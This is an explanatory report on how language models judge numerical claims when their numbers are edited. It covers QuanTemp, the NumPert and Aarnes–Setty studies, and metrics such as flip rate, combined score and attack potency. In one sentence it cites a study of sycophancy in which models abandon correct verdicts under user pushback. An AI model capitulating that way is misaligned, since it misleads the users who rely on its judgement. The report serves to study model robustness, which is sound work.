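# How changed numbers and hedges affect language models' judgements of whether claims are true

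## Checking claims against evidence, and why claims are edited

In this report, claim verification means deciding whether a claim is true or false by comparing it with supplied evidence. Fact-checkers at organisations such as PolitiFact, Snopes and Full Fact do this by hand. Researchers have built programs to help them, and many of these now use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) reports that 36% of the check-worthy claims from US presidential debates contain quantities, and warns that a figure can give a statement undeserved credibility.

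*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) gives the example of a claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020. The evidence is a passage quoting the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which put that month's rate at 3.5 percent, so the right verdict is true. When "3.5%" in the claim was changed to "six percent" and the evidence stayed the same, the right verdict became false, but a language model working from instructions alone still answered "true".

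That mistake casts doubt on the model's correct answer to the original claim. A model can get the original right by comparing 3.5 with 3.5, or by surface matching, which means noticing that the claim and evidence share a topic, a month and most of their words without comparing the quantities. An ordinary accuracy score counts both as correct. Researchers therefore make controlled edits to claims, which the papers call perturbations, to distinguish the two at least partly.

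Any model that outputs a truth label for a claim is a veracity classifier. One way to get one is to prompt a general-purpose model. Aarnes and Setty tell the model that it is a professional fact-checker, hand it the claim and the evidence, and ask for "true" or "false" in a fixed format that a script can read. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The other way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of this one task. A fine-tuned classifier receives the same claim and evidence but need not write anything. In the 2026 study a small added layer computes

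$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers in which the model has summarised its input, $w$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output $\hat{y}$ stands for the probability that the claim is true.

### QuanTemp, a collection of real claims

Most of the tests on edited numbers start from QuanTemp. V and colleagues gathered 139,926 English-language fact-checks from 45 organisations and used a grammatical parser to keep the claims that contain quantities, which left 15,514. They checked a sample of 1,000 and judged that the filter had chosen correctly in 95% of cases. Nearly half of the claims concern statistics, about a quarter concern dates or periods, and the rest involve ranges or comparisons.

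Each claim is labelled False (58% of the collection), True (19%) or Conflicting (23%). False is the most common label because of the claims fact-checkers choose to write about. A Conflicting claim is partly wrong, such as a sentence with two figures, only one of which is correct.

The collection has two kinds of evidence. The first comes from web searches, from which V and colleagues removed every result from more than 150 fact-checking domains so that no model could look up the verdict. The second consists of the justification paragraphs from the fact-checking articles themselves. They call this gold evidence, a general term for evidence chosen in advance as relevant to the claim, so that search errors play no part. Gold evidence raised the macro-F1 of their fine-tuned classifier only to 62.85, from 57.12 with the best set of searched evidence. (F1 combines how often a model is right when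 it gives a label with how many of that label's claims it finds; macro-F1 averages this over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.) Much of the difficulty therefore lies in reading the evidence rather than finding it.

*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) introduces QuanTemp++, a successor to QuanTemp that pairs each claim with relevant evidence from an open collection. The two central studies of edited numbers use the original QuanTemp. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tests ten existing models on the edits, and Aarnes and Setty's 2026 paper repeats the edits and adds fine-tuning.

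Before editing any claims, both studies keep only those labelled True or False. Aarnes and Setty (2025) excluded Conflicting claims as inherently ambiguous. Editing would make them more ambiguous, because no simple rule determines whether a half-right claim becomes false or stays conflicting when one number is changed. Both studies also remove verdict summaries from the evidence, because a fact-check usually states its ruling somewhere, and a model that finds the ruling can judge the claim without checking the figures.

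The cut may not remove every hint of the verdict. The journalist had already judged the original claim when writing the remaining text, and a model could pick up that stance and apply it to the edited claim. The passages are long enough for this to matter, with a median of 535 words in the 2026 study's test set.

### The editing procedure

The steps are nearly the same in both studies.

1. A tagging program, spaCy, marks the numbers in the claim and sorts them into types such as percentages, sums of money and dates.
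2. In NumPert, a second program turns numbers written as words into digits, so that all claims start from the same form.
3. A script edits the marked numbers. It may write a number in words, round it and add "about", widen it to a range, swap in a random number, hide the digits or put a minus sign in front.
4. The type of edit fixes the new label. No one consults the evidence again at this point.
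5. In NumPert, people then read the edited claims and discard the invalid ones.
6. The model receives the edited claim with the same evidence and the same instructions, and the researchers compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the unedited claims.

An edit is label-preserving if the correct verdict stays the same afterwards, as when "3.5%" is rewritten as "three point five percent". A label-changing edit (called "label-flipping" in the papers) turns a true claim into a false one, as when "3.5%" is replaced with "six percent". A robust model should keep its verdict after a label-preserving edit and change it after a label-changing one.

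The hand check matters because step 4 can mislabel claims. Suppose a claim says that a company earned more than $5 million, and the evidence says $6 million. Changing the 5 to a 4 leaves the claim true, but the rule labels it false.

The number of true claims that each edit could be applied to varies a good deal:

| Edit | True claims edited, NumPert | True claims edited, 2026 study (test set) | Versions of each true claim |
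|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 213 | 216 | label-preserving and label-changing |
| Rounding with "about" | 170 | 139 | label-preserving and label-changing |
| Range | 188 | 190 | label-preserving and label-changing |
| Random number | 213 | 216 | label-changing only |
| Hidden digits | 213 | 216 | label-changing only |
| Minus sign | 51 | 52 | label-changing only |

About 50 claims have the minus-sign edit, so a single verdict changes a model's accuracy on it by about two percentage points. Small differences between models on that row are therefore not very reliable.

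False claims go through the same edits, but their label always stays False. Aarnes and Setty explain that a claim can be false for several reasons at once and that a true counterpart is often impossible to construct. One example from QuanTemp is the false claim that US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican tax plan. Changing either number would not make the claim true. Both figures appear in the evidence, but the increase would fall on only 8 million households earning up to about $86,000, and most households in the lower income groups would see no increase.

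Because of this one-sidedness, a model that answers "false" to everything gets a perfect score on label-changing edits. Aarnes and Setty found a mild case of this in 2026, when an untrained model's bias towards "false" inflated its score on edited claims from AVeriTeC, another collection of fact-checked claims. A high score on label-changing edits shows good judgement only if the same model also still answers "true" after label-preserving edits.

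### Earlier tests of fact-checking models

Researchers were editing claims while keeping the evidence the same before the current generation of language models. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, did this with FEVER, a collection of short claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. They wrote 65 rules for common sentence patterns such as "X was directed by Y". Twenty-three rules rephrased a claim without changing its verdict, and 42 negated it. The rules produced 29,495 new claims from 2,708 existing ones.

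All six complete systems that Thorne and Vlachos tested lost between 11 and 29 percentage points of accuracy. Imperfect search does not explain the losses, since two models that received the correct evidence directly still lost about 20 points. One of these models fell from 89% accuracy to 77% on rephrased claims and 57% on simply negated ones. They suspected that the models depended on word overlap, which is high even between opposites such as "was directed by" and "was not directed by". The same surface-matching explanation was applied to GPT-5 several years later.

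Thorne and Vlachos also used negation to turn refuted claims into supported ones, a direction that the later number studies avoid. For example, FEVER contains the refuted claim that the film *Bullitt* was directed by Phillip D'Antoni, who in fact produced it. Adding "not" makes the claim supported. This works because a FEVER claim usually asserts a single fact, which politicians' claims about tax plans seldom do. Even so, when Thorne and Vlachos inspected 300 of their machine-made claims, they rejected 30 as ungrammatical or nonsensical.

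In *Exploring the numerical reasoning capabilities of language models*, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) tested models on data in tables, using a hierarchy of numerical skills, and found that no model did well across all of them. Aarnes and Setty took their list of edits from that hierarchy. They also criticise the earlier work for using short synthetic inputs and not fully explaining how the numbers were changed, which is part of their case for using real claims with article-length evidence.

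FactEval, by Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), examines how textual edits in general affect fact verification by large language models. Aarnes and Setty cite it among several studies that found such models brittle when the text changes. In their 2026 paper they cite it again, alongside their own results, for the finding that small changes can overturn a model's verdict. The evidence about particular number edits comes mainly from the two later studies.

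### Numerical fact-checking in 2026

The CheckThat! lab is an annual competition at the European evaluation conference CLEF. Its 2025 contest on numerical claims drew 13 teams and 258 valid entries, according to the overview by V, Setty and colleagues. The organisers changed the task for 2026. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, in which each training claim comes with evidence and 20 chains of reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini, only some of which reach the right verdict. Entrants build a model that ranks the chains and then chooses a verdict. The data cover English, Spanish and Arabic. The lab ranks entrants by the average of macro-F1 and a measure of how many useful chains are ranked in the top five.

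Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) and reached a macro-F1 of 58.98 in English. Their F1 was 88.77 on False claims but 12.74 on Conflicting claims. In Arabic, where they used a different model and the test set had no Conflicting claims, macro-F1 was 84.85. Much of the remaining difficulty in English therefore comes from Conflicting claims, which the studies of edited numbers leave out, so a high score on their True-or-False version of the task doesn't establish that a model can do the full task.

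The English figure is close to 58.32, the best result V and colleagues reported in 2024. This doesn't show that the field has made no progress, because the 2026 lab used new test sets and the English figure comes from a small model judging the reasoning of another small model.

Prompted models also make many mistakes when they are given the evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 AveriTeC claims, each with its annotated evidence mixed in among unrelated passages. The claims were not specifically numerical. The models chose from four verdicts, including "not enough information". A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family was right on 156. The larger models declined to decide far more often, and were no more accurate when they did decide.

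### Which models the two central studies tested

Aarnes and Setty give exact version dates for the commercial models in their 2025 study. They identify the open-weight models, which anyone can download, by name and size, so we know only that those models are no newer than the paper.

| Study | Model | Date of the version tested |
|---|---|---|
| NumPert, November 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 |
| | GPT-4o | August 2024 |
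| | o3 | April 2025 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 |
| | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| | Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1-32B, Qwen3-32B | no later than November 2025 |
| | Llama 3.2-1B, Mistral-7B (appendix only) | no later than November 2025 |
| 2026 study, October 2026 | Qwen3 in five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | no later than November 2025 for the 32B model; no later than October 2026 for the rest |
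| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | training knowledge ends January 2025 |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | no later than October 2026 |

In 2025 they ran DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without written-out reasoning, so the two settings can be compared within each model. In 2026 they fine-tuned the four smaller Qwen3 models and only prompted the others.

GPT-5.4 Pro, the newest model in either study, is older than the strongest models of December 2026. Its scores show that weaknesses with edited numbers persisted after GPT-5, but they don't show how the strongest current models would do on the same claims.

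## Measuring how verdicts change

The most direct measure of what an edit does is the flip rate, the share of claims on which the model's verdict differs before and after the edit. For $n$ claims it is

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[v(c'_i,e_i)\neq v(c_i,e_i)\big],$$

where $c_i$ is an original claim, $c'_i$ is its edited version, $e_i$ is the evidence and $v$ is the model's verdict. The bracket counts as 1 if the two verdicts differ and as 0 if they agree.

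This formula doesn't use the correct label, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing the kind of edit. A model gets one of its two verdicts wrong if it changes its verdict after a label-preserving edit or keeps it after a label-changing edit. On true claims, a perfect model has a flip rate of 0% after label-preserving edits and 100% after label-changing edits.

For a claim that starts out true, there are four possible pairs of verdicts:

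| Verdict on original | Verdict on edited claim | Flip? | If the edit preserves the label | If the edit changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | no | both right | right, then wrong |
| true | false | yes | right, then wrong | both right |
| false | true | yes | wrong, then right | both wrong |
| false | false | no | both wrong | wrong, then right |

A high flip rate after label-changing edits is therefore a good sign only if the verdicts change from "true" to "false". A model that classifies the original claim as false and the edited claim as true has also flipped, but both of its verdicts are wrong.

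### Counting the direction of each change

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) studies language models that grade other models' answers. It introduces the Verdict Switch Rate, which is the share of verdicts that change from correct to incorrect plus the share that change from incorrect to correct. The change in accuracy is the difference between those two shares, so switches in opposite directions cancel out. In one test of Llama-3-70B, hedging phrases switched 2.6% of verdicts from correct to incorrect and 10.9% from incorrect to correct. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points, while the Verdict Switch Rate was 13.5%.

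With two labels and a label-preserving edit, the Verdict Switch Rate equals the flip rate. With three or more labels, the two rates can differ because a model may move from one wrong label to another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both had flip rates of about 19.5% under one kind of prompt change, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8, because more of Qwen's flips were between wrong labels.

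The Verdict Switch Rate does not work for edits that change a claim's correct label. If an edit makes a true claim false, a model that answers "true" both times goes from correct to incorrect without changing its verdict.

It can also help to divide the number of changes in a given direction by the number of claims that could have changed that way. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) does this for models that reconsider an answer during a debate. It reports the share of right answers that a model abandons and, separately, the share of wrong answers that it corrects. A model that starts with 95% of its answers right would correct only 5% of all items even if it fixed every mistake.

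Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, similarly object to using a single flip rate for models that face pushback from a user, because it counts corrections and capitulations alike. They also compare each replay with a control in which they delete the user's line. An equivalent control for edited claims would be to submit the unedited claim twice and count how often the verdict changes. Aarnes and Setty kept such accidental changes rare by setting the models' randomness to zero in 2025 and nearly zero in 2026, but they don't report how often verdicts changed between repeated runs.

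### Why NumPert's "drop" is not a flip rate

In NumPert, Aarnes and Setty report accuracy on the edited claims and how much it differs from accuracy on the original claims. When an edit preserves the label, newly wrong and newly correct verdicts offset each other in that difference. Suppose that among 213 claims a model newly misjudges 20 and newly gets 22 right. Its accuracy rises by less than one point, but its flip rate is almost 20%.

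After a label-changing edit the difference is harder to interpret. Accuracy on the originals is the share of claims that the model calls true, and accuracy on the edited claims is the share that it calls false. If $t$ is the share of originals called true and $t'$ is the share of edited claims called true, then

$$\text{published change}=(1-t')-t=1-(t+t').$$

This difference depends only on the sum of $t$ and $t'$, which measures how readily the model says "true" overall. A model that always answers "false" therefore shows a gain of 100 points. A model that tosses a coin scores about 50% on both the original and the edited claims, so it shows no drop, and neither does a perfect model. The drops of "up to 62%" in NumPert's abstract are differences of this kind.

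GPT-5 (August 2025) shows this effect. It called 76.15% of the original true claims true, compared with 85.38% for GPT-4o-mini (July 2024). After number-word edits that changed the value, GPT-5 was right on 86.38% of claims, so its published change is a gain of 10.23 points. Part of that gain comes from GPT-5's greater readiness to answer "false", which lowers its accuracy on the originals and raises it on the edited claims.

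The two accuracies also cover different sets of claims. The baseline includes 260 true claims, but each edit applies to only some of them. If the claims that a script can edit are easier or harder to judge than the rest, the published change also reflects that difference.

### A combined score on the same claims

NumPert's tables contain what is needed for a better comparison. The number-word edit has a label-preserving and a label-changing version of each of the same 213 true claims. Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 100 gives a score that a model cannot raise simply by favouring one answer:

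$$\text{combined score}=A_{\text{preserved}}+A_{\text{changed}}-100.$$

This score is the percentage of preserved claims that the model calls true minus the percentage of changed claims that it calls true. A model that ignores the number calls both versions true equally often, so it scores 0 whatever its bias towards answering true or false. A perfect model scores 100. Medical statisticians use the same measure, called Youden's J, to evaluate diagnostic tests.

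GPT-4o-mini was right on 92.96% of the preserved claims and 56.81% of the changed ones, for a score of 49.8. GPT-5 was right on 77.00% and 86.38%, for a score of 63.4. The table also includes two other models. All four were prompted zero-shot, meaning they had instructions but no worked examples.

| Model and version date | Preserved claims right | Changed claims right | Combined score | Published change |
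|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 92.96% | 56.81% | 49.8 | −28.58 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, no later than November 2025 | 86.38% | 68.54% | 54.9 | −18.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, June 2025 | 79.81% | 83.57% | 63.4 | +0.88 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 77.00% | 86.38% | 63.4 | +10.23 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same combined score, though their published changes differ by more than nine points. When Gemini wrote out its reasoning, its published gain on this edit was 11.09 points, the largest of any model, but its combined score was about 54, roughly the same as Llama's.

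The combined score is also the lowest possible percentage of claims on which the model got both versions right. GPT-5 was right on 164 preserved claims and 184 changed ones, a total of 348 correct verdicts on 213 claims, so it must have got both versions right for at least 135 claims (63.4%). It did so for at most 164 (77.0%), the number of preserved claims it got right. The same reasoning gives 106 to 121 claims (49.8% to 56.8%) for GPT-4o-mini. The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5 got both versions right more often, even though GPT-4o-mini did much better on the preserved claims alone.

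Data on each claim would replace these ranges with exact figures. They would also show whether two models fail on the same claims, and whether a model that misses a changed number had judged the original claim correctly. Aarnes and Setty report a both-right rate, called pair accuracy, for a later experiment that changes the evidence instead of the claim.

### Pooling changed claims with claims that were already false

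Aarnes and Setty's 2026 study includes a set of 2,633 Spanish claims, of which only 200 are true. By October 2026, they had tested Qwen3-8B, before any fine-tuning, on edited versions of these claims. They report 97.17% accuracy on edits that alter a value.

Of the 6,131 edited claims behind that figure, however, only 553 were true before the edit. The other 5,578 were already false, so the model could get them right by repeating its first verdict. A model that missed all 553 and got the rest right would still score 91%. On claims whose correct verdict changed, Qwen3-8B scored 73.71%. That score covers 717 claims, because it also includes 164 with a random replacement number. Aarnes and Setty point out this problem and give the separate figures in an appendix.

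Macro-F1 shows part of the model's weakness. Across all the Spanish claims, edited and unedited, the model's accuracy was 96.44% but its macro-F1 was 76.88. When it answered "true", it was right only 42.4% of the time. But macro-F1 doesn't show which edits caused the mistakes, so the clearest report gives separate figures for claims that stay true, claims that become false and claims that were false all along.

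### Unreadable answers

The 73.71% also leaves out most of the model's answers. Aarnes and Setty's script accepts an answer only if it follows the required format exactly, and their main accuracy figures exclude the rest. The untuned Qwen3-8B gave a readable answer on 175 of the 717 changed Spanish claims and was right on 129 of those. If the 542 unreadable answers count as errors, its accuracy is 17.99%.

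The lower figure is the relevant one for a newsroom that needs a verdict on every claim. It is a poor measure of whether the model can compare numbers, because a model may reach the right verdict but present it in the wrong form. Aarnes and Setty write that the true value lies between the two figures, which is plausible but assumes that the unreadable answers were no more accurate than the readable ones. If every unreadable answer contained the right verdict, accuracy would be 94%.

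One of their own checks in English shows how misleading it can be to leave out rejected answers. With a prompt that included examples of mismatched numbers, the strict script rejected 58.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Of these, 96.8% contained a verdict in the right form, usually followed by a paragraph of explanation. A more lenient script that picked out these verdicts raised accuracy on label-changing edits from 72.20% to 78.50%, but lowered it on label-preserving edits from 79.05% to 71.50%. The rejected answers tended to be "false", so leaving them out had made the model look worse at spotting wrong numbers and better at accepting correct ones.

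This matters more for some models than for others. On label-changing edits in English, GPT-5.4 Pro (no later than October 2026) gave unreadable answers 3% of the time, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (training knowledge to January 2025) and 18% for the untuned Qwen3-8B. In NumPert, most models gave almost no unreadable answers, but DeepSeek-R1-32B (no later than November 2025) gave them 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning without worked examples.

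The treatment of unreadable answers can even decide which model comes out ahead. On the AVeriTeC claims, the untuned Qwen3-8B gave no readable verdict in 281 of 750 cases, while a fine-tuned version always gave one. Aarnes and Setty compared the two in three ways:

- Leaving out unreadable answers, the fine-tuned model was 2.11 points worse.
- Using only the 469 cases that both models answered readably, it was 1.07 points worse.
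- Counting unreadable answers as errors, it was 33.60 points better.

### Telling a real difference from chance

A score from a few hundred claims would be somewhat different on another few hundred. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports a 95% interval beside each flip rate to show this uncertainty. In its education cases, changing a demographic detail flipped no verdicts, yet the interval runs from 0% to 3.4%, because a low but nonzero flip rate could easily produce no flips in a sample of that size. The same method (the Wilson interval) gives a range of about 81% to 90% for GPT-5's score of 86.38% on changed number-words. Only 51 claims have a minus-sign edit, so the interval around a mid-range score on those claims is about 25 points wide.

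When two models judge the same claims, a paired test such as McNemar's makes better use of the data. It ignores claims that both models get right or both get wrong. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of the remaining claims, as in a series of coin tosses. Aarnes and Setty used the test to compare two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B on 6,175 English cases. One version was right on 78 cases that the other got wrong, and the reverse was true of 36. If the models were equally good, the probability of a split at least that uneven (the p-value) would be about 1 in 10,000.

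A difference can have a small p-value and still be small. Those 42 extra wins amount to 0.68 percentage points. The gap for AVeriTeC was larger, at 1.07 points, but its p-value was 0.511, so a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time.

The bootstrap estimates how large a difference might be. A program draws cases at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the original size. It computes the difference between the models on that set, then repeats the process, 10,000 times in this study. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which runs from 0.34 to 1.02 for the 0.68-point difference. The bootstrap is paired because each draw includes both models' verdicts on the same case.

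These intervals may be too narrow because the tests, as Aarnes and Setty describe them, treat every version of a claim as a separate observation. The 6,175 English cases consist of 879 original claims and 5,296 edited versions of them, and a model that misreads one passage of evidence may fail on several versions at once. Resampling whole claims, each with all its versions, would account for these related failures.

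NumPert reports no significance tests. The 2026 study reports them for only some of its comparisons, and its scores for GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini on edited English claims come from single runs without confidence intervals. Large gaps on the more common edits are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between models could be.

### Checking that the edited claims are valid

All these measures depend on the edited claims being labelled correctly, which the labelling rules cannot guarantee. In one of the 2026 study's examples, "over 30 million filed" becomes "over 10–15 million filed". The study labels the result false, though more than 30 million is also more than 15 million. If 5% of the claims labelled false were still true, a perfect model would score 95% on them, and a model that always output "false" would score 100%.

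In 2019, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed a measure called attack potency, which gives less credit to editing methods that produce many invalid claims. For an editing method $a$ tested on a set of systems $S$,

$$\text{potency}(a)=c_a\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}(1-f_s),$$

where $f_s$ is system $s$'s score on the edited claims, from 0 to 1, and $c_a$ is the share of those claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules of the task. They estimated $c_a$ by inspecting about 100 claims from each method without knowing which method had produced them.

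Weighting average loss by the share of valid claims reversed the ranking of automatic paraphrasing and hand-written rules. Paraphrasing caused the largest average loss from a perfect score, 65.64%, but only 34% of its claims were valid, so its potency was 22.32%. Hand-written rules caused a slightly smaller loss, 63.16%, but 89.5% of their claims were valid, so their potency was 56.53%. Paraphrases were also less potent than unedited claims, which scored 43.46%.

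Multiplying by $c_a$ is a rough correction, because the average loss still includes "errors" on claims with wrong labels. If the systems had judged every valid paraphrase correctly and failed only on invalid ones, the formula would still give the paraphrases a positive potency. An earlier version by Thorne and Vlachos avoids this problem. It discards invalid claims, measures the error rate on the rest and multiplies that rate by the share of claims accepted. However, someone must check every claim, which is laborious for thousands of machine-made edits.

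*AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) automatically checks whether rewrites that are supposed to keep a claim's meaning actually do. A program breaks the original and the rewrite into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and sometimes a modifier such as a date, and compares them. In one example, the original claim says falsely that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, and the rewrite changes the year to 2007, the date in the evidence. The model may then change its verdict to "true", but it hasn't been fooled, because the claim now has the right date.

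Human annotators judged 217 of 420 machine-written rewrites invalid. In one test, rewrites by Mistral-7B changed the verdict of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B fact-checker 55.79% of the time, but the success rate fell to 33.50% when AtomEval counted only valid rewrites. When AtomEval flagged a rewrite for distorting a claim's central fact, annotators agreed only about 77% of the time.

For edited numbers, AtomEval is suitable only when the edit is meant to keep the claim's label the same. Its main test rejects a rewrite if one of a statement's four parts has changed while the other three still match, and a label-changing edit makes that kind of change on purpose. AtomEval also matches parts by how similar their wording is, so it could miss a small change in a figure or reject a correct figure written in words.

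People can also check a sample of edits before using them as a test. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, had a language model and a human expert each insert errors of increasing severity into correct answers. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs without knowing which version was the machine's, and rated 85% of them as ties. For number edits, a similar check would compare a random sample of changed claims with their evidence and publish the share with the right label. Aarnes and Setty do not report this share for the 2026 test set.

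## Numbers changed to a different value

Aarnes and Setty use several edits to put wrong numbers into claims, including the number-word edit and random replacement. The number-word edit replaces digits with words. One version keeps the value, so "12" becomes "twelve" and a true claim stays true. In the other, a script raises the value by 10% before writing it out, to make a true claim false. The script edits counts, percentages and sums of money. It does not change dates or ordinals such as "third", and in expressions of time it edits only plain counts, such as the 24 in "24 hours".

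Random replacement leaves the number in digits but puts in a different one of the same length. "100,000" might become "423,823", for example.

### One claim through both edits

In April 2020 Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, tweeted that federal stimulus money came to more than $300,000 per reported COVID-19 case in states like Montana and Nebraska, but only about $12,000 in New York. The figures came from KFF Health News' *Furor Erupts*, an analysis of the first $30 billion in grants to hospitals and doctors. Hall and Roesch (2020), in *What Gov. Cuomo got right about disparity between states in COVID-19 funding*, checked the tweet for PolitiFact and rated it Mostly True. The figures matched the analysis, but Cuomo didn't mention that the money went to health care providers, not to the states. V and colleagues converted that rating to True.

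The edits change it as follows. The figures in the last row are only illustrative.

| Version | Montana and Nebraska | New York | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | more than $300,000 | about $12,000 | true |
| Number words, same value | more than three hundred thousand dollars | about twelve thousand dollars | true |
| Number words, raised by 10% | more than three hundred and thirty thousand dollars | about thirteen thousand, two hundred dollars | false |
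| Random replacement | more than $742,916 | about $58,304 | false |

A random replacement usually changes the value by much more than 10%. If every six-digit number is equally likely, a replacement for 300,000 has about a 7% chance (60,000 in 900,000) of being within 10% of it. The chance is about 1% for 100,000 and 20% for 900,000.

Several published examples of number-word edits don't follow the 10% rule. In 2025, Aarnes and Setty illustrated the edit by changing 5,000,000 dollars to "fifty million" and 12 to "fifteen". In their 2026 paper, they changed "3.5%" to "six percent" in one example and "thirty-five percent" in another. The raised version of Cuomo's claim, which comes from NumPert's test data, does follow the rule. The 10% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to NumPert's scores, but a less certain one to the 2026 scores.

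### Results without worked examples

All the scores in this part are zero-shot. Writing a number in words without changing its value made little difference to accuracy. Aarnes and Setty report eleven sets of results for NumPert's eight main models, counting runs with and without written-out reasoning separately. In ten of them, accuracy on claims with the numbers written in words was within three points of accuracy on the original claims. The exception was GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), which gained 7.57 points, perhaps partly because the baseline covers more claims.

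The 2026 results were similar. GPT-5.4 Pro (no later than October 2026) judged 81.43% of same-value claims correctly, 3.31 points above its score on the originals, while Qwen3-32B (no later than November 2025) scored 3.25 points lower than on the originals. The scores of Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed by about a point or less.

This stability could mean that the models match "twelve thousand" with "12,000", or that they ignore the amount. Changing the value helps distinguish these explanations. The table gives the models' accuracy in NumPert on originally true claims that each edit made false.

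| Model and version date | Written-out reasoning | Changed number words | Random replacement | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | no | 56.81% | 78.87% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | no | 73.24% | 90.61% | 17.4 |
| o3, April 2025 | yes | 84.98% | 88.73% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | no | 83.57% | 96.71% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | yes | 82.63% | 89.67% | 7.0 |
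| GPT-5, August 2025 | yes | 86.38% | 89.20% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, no later than November 2025 | no | 68.54% | 91.08% | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no later than November 2025 | no | 56.34% | 88.73% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no later than November 2025 | yes | 69.43% | 84.73% | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, no later than November 2025 | no | 58.78% | 84.51% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, no later than November 2025 | yes | 78.24% | 87.88% | 9.6 |

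Every model scored higher on random replacements (79% to 97%) than on changed number words (56% to 86%). GPT-4o-mini still answered "true" to 92 of the 213 claims with changed number words. When claims were already false before the edit, all eight models answered correctly about 95% to 98% of the time on both edits.

In the 2026 tests, Aarnes and Setty found the same order:

- GPT-5.4 Pro (no later than October 2026) scored 86.06% on changed number words and 90.14% on random replacements.
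- Gemini 2.5 Flash (training knowledge to January 2025) scored 86.05% and 92.06%.
- Qwen3-32B (no later than November 2025) scored 78.89% and 86.41%.
- Qwen3-8B (no later than October 2026), before any fine-tuning, scored 69.59% and 86.98%.

Qwen3-32B's results are within two points of its NumPert results with reasoning, so the tests seem fairly repeatable. GPT-5.4 Pro did no better than GPT-5 on changed number words, missing about one in seven. But it accepted more of the same-value claims, so its combined score was higher, at 67.5 compared with 63.4 for GPT-5. With about 215 claims in each test, this difference could be due to chance.

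### Models with and without written-out reasoning

Aarnes and Setty ran three models with and without written-out reasoning, and the reasoning helped two of them. It raised accuracy on changed number words by 13 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 19 points for Qwen3-32B. Their accuracy on same-value number words changed by two points or less, so the gains did not come simply from answering "false" more often.

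Reasoning did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy on changed number words fell by about a percentage point, and its accuracy on same-value number words fell from 79.81% to 71.76%, meaning it rejected more of the correct figures.

On random replacements, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by three points but lowered DeepSeek's by four and Gemini's by seven. Formatting may explain some of Gemini's drop, since 3.3% of its answers were unreadable with reasoning switched on. Its scores on changed number words and random replacements both correspond to whole numbers of claims out of 213, so Aarnes and Setty may have counted unreadable answers to those two edits as errors.

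The results for DeepSeek and Qwen may arise because a model that writes out its reasoning can convert "three hundred and thirty thousand" to 330,000 and compare it with the 300,000 in the evidence. This conversion would help little with random replacements, which are already in digits. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Qwen3-32B wrote longer reasoning when its answer was wrong. On claims with number-word edits, it averaged 796 tokens (words or pieces of words) for wrong answers and 378 for right ones. For random replacements, the averages were 713 and 364. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, since a confusing claim could lead to both.

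### Notation and size change together

A changed number word is only slightly wrong, whereas a random replacement stays in digits and is usually far off. The gap between the two edits therefore doesn't isolate the effect of writing numbers in words. A model could do worse on number words because of the notation, the small difference in value, or both.

Write $A$ for a model's accuracy on true claims that an edit has made false. The gap then splits into two parts:

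$$A_{\text{digits, large}}-A_{\text{words, 10\%}}=\underbrace{\left(A_{\text{digits, large}}-A_{\text{digits, 10\%}}\right)}_{\text{effect of size}}+\underbrace{\left(A_{\text{digits, 10\%}}-A_{\text{words, 10\%}}\right)}_{\text{effect of notation}}$$

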